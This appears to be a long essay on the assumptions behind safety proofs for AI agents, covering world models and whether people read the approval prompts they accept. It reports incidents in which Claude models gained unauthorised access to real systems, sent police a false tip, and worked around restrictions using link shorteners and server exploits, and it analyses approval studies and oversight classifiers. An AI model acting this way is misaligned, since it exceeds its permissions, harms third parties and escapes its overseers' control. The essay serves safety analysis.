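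Even perfect rules for how the environment changes would leave out some facts about it, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge. For example, whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that don't follow from physics alone. Similarly, for the database agent, someone has to check which database the customers are using today.

### Is the world too complex to model?

The main objection to this plan is that the world may be too complex for a sufficiently accurate model to exist. Dalrymple and colleagues have three replies.

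They first reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose a proof covers $n$ steps, and at each step the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$. The guarantee then holds in the real world with probability at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

If the model is wrong once in a thousand steps, a run of 200 steps is safe with a probability of at least 82%. For a probability of 99%, the model could be wrong only about once in 20,000 steps. This is a useful way to state a guarantee, but it requires knowing the error rate $\epsilon$. The engineer could use the server's logs to estimate how often labels change, but the logs record normal operation, and an attacker who controls the agent's output can wait for a moment when the model is wrong.

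The second reply is that an AI system must have an accurate picture of the world to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably, so accurate models must be possible. This argument has some force in the case of a hostile superhuman planner, the case that most concerns Dalrymple and colleagues. It has little bearing on accidents, because an agent can delete a company's billing records without understanding the company. Also, an expert can't audit an accurate picture of the world that exists only inside a neural network.

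Finally, they argue that the objection applies to every approach to safety, because any approach relies on beliefs about the world that might be false. A world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. That is true, and L3M's builders can defend naming their assumption about Git in the same way. But some approaches require more assumptions than others. A proof about an agent with a web browser needs a model of everyone who runs a website, not just the one computer that would be enough if the agent were disconnected.

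### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to test these ideas in its Safeguarded AI programme, directed by Dalrymple. Its original plan (ARIA, 2025) described a £59 million effort to build a "gatekeeper", which would use a formal world model and safety specifications to reduce the risks from other AI agents that manage cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment. One group of researchers would design mathematical languages for the models. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the ultimate goal was to "soundly over approximate" many areas of application.

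The programme has since changed direction twice. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) dropped its plan to invest in specialised AI systems that would use these tools, because general-purpose AI had improved faster than expected, and put the effort into the tools themselves. It later moved the main focus of the applied work from cyber-physical systems to cybersecurity. ARIA's revised programme thesis describes a toolkit that large numbers of AI agents can use to produce formally verified artifacts. Its guiding questions still include how to expand the types of system that people can formally model.

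Faithful models for cybersecurity should be easier to write, since much of the environment is software with documented behaviour. But the shift to cybersecurity makes the programme less likely to show soon whether a world model of a physical site can support a quantitative guarantee.

### Four ways a model fails

A model has the wrong identity for something when $\alpha$ assigns a real thing to the wrong state, for example by treating a production database as a test copy. In one of the cybersecurity tests that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, a Claude model similarly wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation because it didn't recognise the organisations vouching for the servers' security certificates (Fortune, 2026). It published a software package that 15 real systems installed. A scaffold proof allows for any of the AI's mistaken beliefs, but not for the same mistake in the scaffold's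 own rules. A rule that trusts a label or a server name could make this mistake.

A proof's model of the environment can also get the boundary wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Each time, Claude's instructions stated that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. Any proof that assumed the test network was closed would not have applied to the actual network.

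A model that starts out accurate can also become inaccurate as the environment changes. Dalrymple and colleagues cite evidence that people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they get used to them, so a safety estimate from the first year may not hold in the third. They expect powerful AI to cause such changes itself.

Developers can easily leave other actors out of the model because they are thinking about the agent. These actors include the recovery program in the database example and the 15 systems that installed Claude's package, one of which was a security company's malware scanner. Claude took one action, publishing the package, and the later steps happened on other people's computers, so a model that contains only the agent's actions would omit them.

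One can know where an environment's boundary lies without knowing what is beyond it. When the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 in a simulated network, it deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the test's scope in 9 of 43 runs, and those actions affected real people and organisations.

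### Anthropic's report of October 2026

Those incidents all came from tests in which somebody had asked the AI to attack something. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described cases from other work, including ordinary web tasks. Anthropic sorts them into four groups: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, getting around a restriction on data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

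The clearest case is a false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police. The model was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. Claude submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description.

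The instructions amount to a small environment model, a list of the ways a visit to a web page can do harm. The list is adequate for most pages, since an extra message in a shop's contact form takes somebody only a few seconds to read. But messages from this page's form went to people investigating a killing. The test picked pages at random, so the model had to be right about every page that could come up.

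In another case, Claude couldn't reach a tool on a university's website that it needed for a scientific analysis, and it ended up running commands on the university's server. In a third, it queried a state agency's database without paying the fee. Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. Persistence exposes gaps in environment models, because an agent that keeps trying after the first obstacle will find transitions its developers didn't have in mind. As a small example, a rule about which addresses an agent may fetch assumes that no other address leads to the same page, but a link shortener creates one.

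A verified scaffold could have prevented the false tip by refusing to submit any form, whatever Claude wrote. But someone would have had to think of that rule first, and the test's designers had not.

Claude sent the tip on 18 July. Anthropic found it 72 days later, on 28 September, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by Bot Mutiny. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026), a republished Associated Press story, says the police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October. Anthropic gives the date as 8 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". The harm was small because the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, which had nothing to do with the test's safeguards.

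The earlier break-ins took longer to find. One happened in January 2026, and Anthropic discovered it only in August. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which Anthropic believed Claude could have had internet access. It missed some tests with access because Anthropic was wrong about which tests had it. A second search covered about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as severe.

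These incidents can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the October report gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts reviewed, and that the review is still going on. The incidents do show that professional test designers can be wrong for months about what their tests are connected to.

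Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It moved some public evaluations offline and stopped running others. It is also moving internal agents to centrally managed systems with stronger containment and adjusting how it trains Claude. In Anthropic's tests, new software blocked every case in the report, which is encouraging but expected because the software was built after the cases were known.

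### Isolating the agent

Turning off an agent's internet access reduces how much of the world the environment model has to describe. A proof about an agent in a closed sandbox needs a faithful model of the sandbox and must also assume that no route leads out. Testers can check that assumption before every run by trying to reach an outside address from inside it.

Anthropic's experience suggests that sandboxes fail more often because they are misconfigured than because a model breaks out of the sandbox software. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company found no case of such a breakout during recent internal evaluations. It did find various configuration mistakes that models had used, though none led to a compromise of outside systems. Anthropic has also added a classifier that blocks a tool call if the model seems to be probing the sandbox or has unexpectedly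 gained internet access.

Isolation makes tests less realistic and slows work down. Anthropic had left the internet on in some tests so that it could grade Claude on real-world tasks, for which an offline copy of the web is a poor substitute. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also paused some training and reassigned teams, which had to meet security criteria before returning to their earlier work. These drawbacks seem acceptable for a testing laboratory. The database agent can rehearse on a copy of the server, but someone eventually has to delete the databases on the real server, which may have changed since the copy was made.

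### Writing the limits down

The engineer could instead keep the simple model and write down its assumption that nothing changes a label between the listing and the deletion. The colleague who maintains the recovery program would see at once that this is false, even if the engineer never thought to ask. Similarly, if Anthropic and its testing partner had shared a written statement that the test machines had no route to the internet, either could have tested it in seconds.

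Anthropic seems to agree in part. According to a Korean summary of the October report (2026) on the developer forum PyTorchKR, Anthropic thinks it might have avoided some failures if the tasks had clearly stated their targets, permitted actions and network boundaries. But ambiguous tasks come up every day in real use, so it doesn't rely on clear instructions alone.

Telling an AI about a limit does not enforce it. Anthropic edited the transcript of one break-in to make it clearer that the systems were real, and Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater possibility of harm. Once an assumption is named, engineers can test it or have software check it during the run.

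Keeping an assumption true is much harder than writing it down. Whoever installs the next recovery program has to know that a theorem about an agent depends on labels staying the same. In a large company, that person may never have met the person who relies on the theorem.

### Allowing for more than can happen

With overapproximation, the engineer doesn't need to know what the other programs do. The model allows any label to change at any time, which covers the recovery program and every other program that might relabel a database, including programs not yet written.

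The security company Sophos similarly advises assuming that an agent can reach the whole internet until someone has shown that it is contained. Taken literally, this makes the boundary safe to reason about but leaves the agent little to do, because if any web request might have any effect, a developer can prove an agent safe only if it sends no requests. The developer could let the agent read websites but not submit forms, but that again relies on an assumption about websites, namely that reading them is harmless. The queries to the state agency's database caused trouble without submitting a form.

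Overapproximation also covers only changes that the model's states can express. If the states record only databases and their labels, an engineer can let labels change more often in the model than they do in reality, but the model still can't represent a website starting to use a database whose label stays the same. To represent that, the engineer would have to think of recording which programs depend on which data.

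How much the database agent must be restricted to keep the guarantee depends on the server. If the server can check the label and delete the database in one operation, the guarantee holds however often databases are relabelled, with no further restriction on the agent. If it can't, the scaffold can keep the guarantee only by asking a person before every deletion, even for databases that have always been tests.

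## Whether people examine what they approve

If the scaffold asks a person before every deletion, the proof depends on that person instead of the labels. The scaffold can check that the person answered "yes", but the engineer wants to know whether they read the name of the database first.

### The click and the decision

Let $\text{run}(a)$ mean that the scaffold executes the action $a$, and $\text{yes}(a)$ that it has a person's approval of $a$ on record. For every action on a given list, a proof about an approval gate establishes

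$$\text{run}(a) \Rightarrow \text{yes}(a)$$

The engineer needs something stronger:

$$\text{run}(a) \Rightarrow \text{understood}(a) \land \text{wanted}(a)$$

The approval assumption, $\text{yes}(a) \Rightarrow \text{understood}(a) \land \text{wanted}(a)$, fills the gap between approving an action and understanding and wanting it. No theorem about the scaffold can establish this assumption, because it depends on what the person was thinking when they clicked.

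A builder can avoid assuming that people examine what they approve by promising less. For example, the guarantee "No production database is deleted unless somebody pressed the approve button" holds even if that person pressed it by accident or without reading the request.

Approving a harmless request without thinking does no damage, so it is more useful to test what people do with requests that a careful reader would refuse.

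### Older prompts and warnings

Researchers studied this question long before AI agents existed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) recounts that few Android users paid attention to the permission screens shown when they installed an app, and few understood them. People also tended to accept consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate. Browser security warnings had more mixed results, which depended strongly on the warnings' design. Studies of automation found that people watch a machine less closely when they are busy with something else.

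Agents make the task harder in two ways. First, a coding agent often asks to run a command that it has just composed, whereas an Android app asked for one of a fixed set of permissions, such as access to the camera. Second, the request may not contain the reason to refuse it. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name is unremarkable, but the agent has filled the file with raw invoice rows.

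### The planted commands

The largest of the recent tests comes from Anthropic, which has a stake in the result. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which a research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

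Of the testers, 143, or 13.6%, refused. Testers caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a classifier built on a language model decides whether each tool call may run. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89%, and its rate did not change with the length of the session.

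Anthropic sells both the agent and the classifier, and it published these figures to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The testers were also working in an environment that existed only for the study, where a command that wiped the disk would not have harmed them, so some may have read the command and not cared. People working on their own projects would probably catch more of these commands. It is harder to believe that they would catch nearly all of them, since the commands were obviously dangerous and the testers knew that someone was watching.

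The decline during a session is less certain than the overall rate, because Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous prompt. If it appeared late mainly for people who clicked through quickly and so reached 50 prompts sooner, part of the decline reflects differences between people rather than fatigue.

### Approval in everyday use

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This is weaker evidence that users approve prompts without examining them than it seems, because most requests are harmless and even a perfectly careful user would approve nearly all of them. The evidence is stronger when combined with the fact that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

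In June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. For 43% of active users, such a rule covered a programming language interpreter like Python, which can do almost anything a shell can. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. These users would often have waived the approval that a proof assumes before the agent made its first request.

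Anthropic also compared outcomes in sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, using a model to grade each session for harm. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may also have been doing different kinds of work.

A more charitable interpretation of these habits is that experienced users stop approving each step and supervise in another way. An earlier Anthropic study, as reported by the news site The Decoder, found that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and that users grant more autonomy with experience. It also found that experienced users interrupt the agent more often. That may be sensible supervision, but it can't support a guarantee about what happens before an action, because a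 user may interrupt only after the agent has deleted a database.

### What developers say they do

Surveys can cover real projects, but they rely on self-reports. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers who use coding agents how often they approved seven types of action without close review, and 64% said they often did so for at least one type. By type, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services.

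The survey found little evidence that only generally careless developers approve actions without a close look. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved some type of action this way, compared with 67% of the others, a difference small enough to be chance. A developer can therefore examine every line of a program and pay no attention to the commands the agent ran while writing it.

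Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more without looking closely, so Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, and the gap remained. Developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported more unexamined approvals than other developers for six of the seven types.

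For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose several answers. Of the 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed, a fifth said they approved by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of using an agent to save time.

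About three-quarters of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than other requests, and 56.1% said they would never grant administrator access. If people behave this way, the approval assumption is safer for deletions than for web searches. But 47.7% of these practitioners believe they read carefully, while only 13.6% of Anthropic's testers caught a clearly dangerous command. This gap is a reason not to take the survey answers at face value, although it doesn't measure how much respondents overestimate their own care, because the groups and settings differ.

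Salerno and colleagues conclude that software that learns from past approvals may turn unexamined ones into a standing rule. If someone approves the same kind of request forty times only because they are tired or in a hurry, the software may infer a preference and stop asking for approval.

A refusal can be ambiguous too. One interviewee refused several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and continued in a different way. The interviewee could not tell whether this respected the refusals. The gate theorem applies to individual calls and does not cover whether a person who refuses one call means to rule out every other way of achieving the same result.

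### Rules that say "ask"

Perhaps people should decide what to allow in advance, when they are calm and no task is waiting. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 Americans from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of 18 actions, 11 of which were required by the day's tasks. The other 7 went beyond the tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

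Yan compared three permission designs. In the first, participants decided on every action. In the second, a language model allowed 8 actions and passed the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 that overreached. In the third, participants began by writing a rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

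| Design | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions blocked | Overreaching actions approved when the person was asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person decides every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| A model decides first | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| The person writes rules first | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The rules did worst because people mostly chose ones that postponed the decision. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". An "ask" rule returns the decision to the same person later, in the middle of a task. The 35 people in this group faced 245 overreaching actions in total. Their "never" rules blocked 31, their "allow" rules let 15 through, and their "ask" rules sent 199 back to them, of which they approved 133. People therefore approved nine-tenths of the overreaching actions that went ahead under this design.

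The categories were broad, which explains some of the hesitation. "Never spend money" would have blocked the airport ride that the task required. But breadth can't explain all of it, because every private-information action that day was an overreach, and 23 of the 35 participants still chose "ask" for that category.

It is less clear why people who had written rules approved so much more when asked. Those who chose "never" for an action didn't see prompts for it, so those who did were probably more willing to say yes. This can't explain the difference in blocking, which counts everyone in the group. Yan added some participants to the rules group after random assignment had ended, but the gap was just as large without them. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference is statistically reliable when compared with deciding every action, but not with the model-first design.

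Approving an action outside the task isn't always a mistake. Someone may be pleased that the assistant thought of travel insurance, and so understand and intend their "yes". A better test of the approval assumption is to compare approvals with what participants said, before the simulated day, the assistant should be allowed to do. In 56 cases, an "ask" rule prompted a participant to approve an action for which they had earlier answered "never", and they approved it in 24 of them. They may have changed their minds, but what people approve evidently differs from their settled views quite often.

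Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so a company would learn little about how much control users actually have over their agents by asking whether they feel in control.

### Whether fewer prompts would be enough

A common remedy is to ask less often, so that people have attention to spare for the requests that matter. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, gives this idea a mathematical form. A reviewer who has already handled $\ell$ requests judges the next one reliably with probability

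$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\,\max(0,\, \ell - C)\bigr)$$

where $C$ is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 requests, loses two percentage points with each further one, and levels off at 20% after 65. Turan applied this to 125 agent actions that a guard program had scored for risk. If the guard sent every action to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. If it sent only the riskiest 64%, the figure fell to 42%. More requests for approval made the simulated system less safe.

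This simulation had no human reviewers. Turan labelled the actions and chose the fatigue curve, and acknowledges that the result follows from the curve. Turan also tested how much reviewers agree about which actions are risky, but the three reviewers were language models playing different characters.

Anthropic's experiment supplies some of the missing human data, and it only partly fits Turan's model. Performance did fall as prompts accumulated. But a fresh reviewer in the model catches everything, while Anthropic's testers caught about 17% near the start of a session. Fatigue within the session therefore can't explain most of the misses, although the testers may have arrived with years of practice at dismissing prompts. Even if a scaffold asked only one question a day, people might still answer without thinking.

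Yan's results support the same conclusion. People who received 10 prompts approved slightly more of the overreaching actions than people who received 18. Even 18 prompts are too few to tire anyone much, so this is weak evidence against fatigue, but it shows that fewer prompts don't by themselves produce better answers.

### Prompts that show effects

Defenders of approval can reply that these studies mostly tested bad prompts. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Products give people much more to judge when they preview file edits or outline plans, but they don't offer this for individual commands. A short command can also have effects that its text doesn't show, as `cargo build` did in the example from Zhong and colleagues, so someone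 who approves one blindly isn't necessarily lazy.

The high rejection rate for plans partly supports this defence. A plan is written in plain language, comes at a natural pause and describes something the user has opinions about. However, people may reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers had interrupted an agent because it misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Nobody has published a count of the dangerous steps people catch when they review a plan.

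Hossain and colleagues tested better prompts on 80 volunteers. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces to judge 12 requests, half of them malicious.

| What the prompt showed | Malicious requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
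| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice example, the last interface quotes the instruction about summary totals. Directly above the buttons, it shows that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and is about to send it to the auditor. It doesn't mark this as breaking the instruction, so the user still has to judge whether it does.

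This is the clearest evidence that approval can improve. Unsafe approvals fell by more than half between the first interface and the last, a change that is hard to attribute to chance, and people rejected only a few more harmless requests. Most of the gain came from supplying the facts. The further gain from arranging them is uncertain. After adjustment it was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point deterioration. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, the arrangement made no difference, and people approved 7 of 30 such requests with each of the last two interfaces.

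Even with the best interface, people approved almost a quarter of the malicious requests. Half the requests in the study were malicious, so participants soon had reason to be suspicious, whereas a developer may see hundreds of good requests before a malicious one. The better prompts also took about twice as long to answer as the plain description. Spending half a minute on each decision is reasonable for three decisions a day but not for three hundred, so such prompts are practical only if something else reduces their number.

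Statements about consequences also add to the trusted base. They were always correct in the user study, but the monitor that would have to produce them identified 107 of 120 violations when Hossain and colleagues tested it. The monitor records which files the agent made from which others, much as CaMeL tags its data, and doesn't rely on the agent's own account. But a confidently worded summary that omits the raw rows could mislead a person more than a bare command would.

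Wu and colleagues' survey offers some support from real work. Developers who inspect the exact file changes an agent makes were less likely to approve destructive commands, production changes or access to sensitive data without close review. Seeing the changes may give developers something concrete to check, or careful developers may be more inclined to look at them.

### A classifier in place of the person

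If people miss most dangerous commands and a classifier catches most of them, it makes sense to let the classifier decide. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) explains how its classifier works. Built-in rules allow actions such as reading files and editing code inside the project. Everything else goes to a fast filter, which leans towards blocking and stops 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second stage reasons about whatever the filter stopped, reducing false alarms to 0.4%. When the classifier blocks a call, the agent has to look for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user.

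The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation might lead it to a bad decision. It doesn't receive the results of tool calls either, because malicious instructions usually arrive in them.

The same post gives a less encouraging figure than the August study. Anthropic's staff had collected 52 real cases in which Claude went beyond what the user had authorised, and the classifier let 17% of them through. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. These actions were harder to judge than the planted commands because the agent was trying to help and they looked like reasonable problem-solving. Nobody measured how often people would catch the same 52. Such a test would overstate how well people do anyway, because Anthropic had found some of the cases through an employee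 refusing the request.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as one the user had agreed to. For example, when a user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. The approval assumption therefore remains in another form. The person no longer approves each action individually, but someone still has to work out which actions the person's words were meant to permit.

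Letting a classifier approve actions creates a problem for a proof, because it puts a language model back into the trusted base. The theorem would then guarantee that no listed action runs unless a model approved it. A classifier avoids this problem if it can only refuse actions, on top of rules that the scaffold already enforces, because a mistaken approval then permits nothing that those rules forbid.

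Such a classifier can lack the information it needs, as the database agent shows. It would receive the engineer's request to remove old test databases and the call to delete `orders`, but in the March design it would not receive the listing that shows whether `orders` is a test database. Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about its surroundings, including the state of the Git repository before a destructive Git command, but still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The engineer's deletion is such a change, so the advice depends on the engineer's attention, which is the problem. Adding a person behind the classifier would have helped little in the August experiment, where the testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed.

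### L3M's review exchange

L3M combines an automated reviewer with a person, and it has a theorem about the combination. Eisenach and colleagues reserve review for calls that L3M can neither undo nor confine with a token. Each of these calls goes through a short exchange:

1. A second model, which has no tools of its own, reads the call and the agent's stated reason. It answers "safe" or "wild" and may suggest a way of doing the same work that needs no review.
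2. The agent sees the verdict. It can keep the call, switch to another method or withdraw. If it keeps a call with a "safe" verdict, the call runs.
3. If the agent keeps a call with a "wild" verdict, it has to defend the call, and the reviewer answers again.
4. If they still disagree, L3M shows a person the call, the agent's reason and the reviewer's verdict.

Under the theorem, a reviewed call runs only if the agent kept it after a "safe" verdict or a person approved it after a disagreement. A reply without a readable verdict counts as "wild", and so does a reviewer that L3M can't reach. If no person is present, the default answer to a disagreement is no.

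The exchange greatly reduces the number of questions put to people. In the benchmark runs, where L3M reviewed every shell command, only 2.4% of the reviewed calls would have reached a person. The agent switched about 6% to tools that need no review and withdrew another 2%. Success rates hardly changed, but review increased the number of model calls per attempt by roughly 85%.

These runs do not test the approval assumption, because a fixed setting answered "yes" or "no" in place of a person. They also don't test how well the reviewer judges danger, because the benchmark measures whether agents finish ordinary tasks. The reviewer's first verdict was "safe" for about two-thirds of the calls. When it wasn't, the second round ended in "safe" about nine times in ten. The agent may have given a good explanation, or it may have persuaded the reviewer without one. Anthropic hid the agent's explanations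 from its classifier so that the agent couldn't persuade it, and found that including the agent's messages and tool results made the classifier worse at catching overreach. L3M's design depends on the agent's explanations, and nobody has compared the two approaches on the same dangerous calls.

The person who settles a disagreement also reads the agent's reason, which can leave out where a value came from. Still, this person is better placed than Anthropic's testers were, because the questions are rare and each comes with an explicit objection from the reviewer. People will probably pay more attention under those conditions, but they may still approve too much. In Yan's second design, the model passed all seven overreaching actions to people, who approved almost half of them. Those prompts described the action without giving any objection, so it would be worth testing prompts that include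 one.

Eisenach and colleagues describe review as an extra layer of defence and the tokens as the real boundary, and they accept that a person can still approve a bad call. Their theorem therefore supports the claim that no such call runs without review, but not the claim that no production database is deleted without a person's approval, since a model's verdict is enough for most calls.

L3M also lets people give approval once, in advance. An agent may edit a Makefile (a list of commands for building a program), but L3M runs it without further review only after a person has "blessed" it. The blessing is tied to a fingerprint of the file and the scripts it calls, so any later edit to them cancels it. A scaffold can prove that the approved bytes are the ones that run, but it is still an assumption that the person read them.

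### Measuring the assumption

The vendor's method in Anthropic's experiment can partly test assumptions like PerMIT's A4, that people intend the values they accept. The engineer could have the scaffold occasionally display a request to delete the main customer database, with an approve button that does nothing, and count how often colleagues refuse. This would measure whether they examine requests on their own systems and at their usual pace, but it can't show what they intended when they answered other requests. The test might also change their behaviour, since people who know that some requests are fake could become more alert or take all requests less seriously.

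The engineer could also have the scaffold replace the thirty prompts with one list of every database the agent proposes to delete. The list would show when someone last wrote to each database and how many programs are connected to it, using data from the server rather than the agent's description. One approval would cover that list, and the scaffold would refuse anything else. This design combines the single decision of plan review with the visible consequences of Hossain and colleagues' interface. No study has tested the two together on people doing their own work, where nearly every item on the list really is an old test database.

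## What recorded agent mishaps show about broken assumptions

Experiments with planted commands and prepared servers usually test one assumption at a time. When an agent damages someone's real files, any of the assumptions may have failed. The owners sometimes describe these accidents in public. Their accounts are less reliable than experiments, but they include failures that no researcher thought to test.

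### The 290 reports

Before building YoloFS to undo agents' changes, Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub (where users file bug reports), 31 from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blogs and 11 from the US National Vulnerability Database. The reports cover 13 scaffolds, most often Claude Code (97 reports) and Codex (61). Zhong and colleagues excluded duplicate reports and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

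Of the 290 reports, 158 were classed as incidents, which caused confirmed harm. Another 49 were classed as exploits, in which someone demonstrated an attack, and the other 83 as weaknesses, which are flaws with no demonstrated effect.

Among the 207 incidents and exploits, the most common harm was overwriting (44%), followed by deletion (39%) and leaked secrets (17%). A guarantee that covered only deletion would miss the largest group, which includes an agent that replaced the entire contents of a credentials file with a single setting. The harm reached files outside the project in 42% of cases, so a proof that confines an agent to its project folder would not address the other 58%.

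In 40% of the reports with known recoverability, the owner could not recover everything that was lost (23% recovered nothing and 17% recovered only part). Recovery took substantial effort in another 29% and was easy in 31%, for instance with one Git command.

### What caused the damage

Zhong and colleagues looked for causes in the model, the scaffold and the user. One report can have several causes, so the numbers overlap.

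| Role | Cause | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Model (168 reports) | It took an action that the user didn't intend | 130 |
| | It didn't follow the user's instructions | 56 |
| | It followed an attacker's instructions | 21 |
| Scaffold (218 reports) | Its safeguards failed | 147 |
| | Its fixed rules were too loose or too strict | 130 |
| User (105 reports) | The user had switched on automatic approval | 80 |
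| | The prompt didn't show what the action would do | 31 |

In 77 of the 147 safeguard failures, shell commands fell outside the rules for the scaffold's own file tools. In 52, a command filter could not determine a command's effects, and in 41, a sandbox did not fit the work.

The filters fail because the text that the scaffold checks does not determine what the computer will do, which is also why shell commands strain the call assumption. The sandboxes often blocked test suites, builds and access to graphics processors, yet still let an agent delete any project file it had permission to change. When a sandbox blocks ordinary work, users tend to turn it off, and any guarantee that depends on it no longer applies. Users may also turn off protection against deletion. One Cursor user did so to let the agent clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

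The 31 uninformative prompts are directly relevant to the approval assumption. The 80 cases of automatic approval are a bigger problem for a proof, because the scaffold could have treated the user's setting as approval of every action. If so, the theorem that nothing runs without approval would have been true but would not have helped the user.

Advocates of proofs can cite the failures attributed to the model. In 28 reports, the scaffold dropped the user's instruction from the context when it condensed a long session. Even a better model can't follow an instruction missing from its context, but a rule in the scaffold's code still applies. Only 21 reports involved an attacker's instructions, so most of the model's failures were ordinary mistakes. A worst-case proof covers both mistakes and attacks.

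These counts include the 83 weaknesses, so 218 is not the number of times a scaffold contributed to damage. One of the 290 reports, for example, is a complaint that Codex on Windows asked for approval of every shell command. Zhong and colleagues also sorted causes by who was responsible, so their numbers don't show which of the four assumptions fails most often.

### Small cases of broken assumptions

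Individual reports in the collection are easier to match to assumptions. In one, Anthropic's agent Cowork copied files from a folder synchronised with iCloud and then deleted the originals. The files on the disk were empty placeholders, so the copies were empty too, and the user lost 110 legal documents. The command correctly copied the bytes on the disk, but a tool contract stating that it would copy each document would have been false.

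Two other mishaps concern the call assumption. In one, Codex issued a command on Windows to remove one folder, but a chain of shells parsed it incorrectly and it emptied the entire workspace. In the other, a user interrupted Claude Code and its shell stopped tracking the current folder correctly. A command to delete everything in a build folder ran in the project's main folder instead. That command would have passed a check of its text in either folder.

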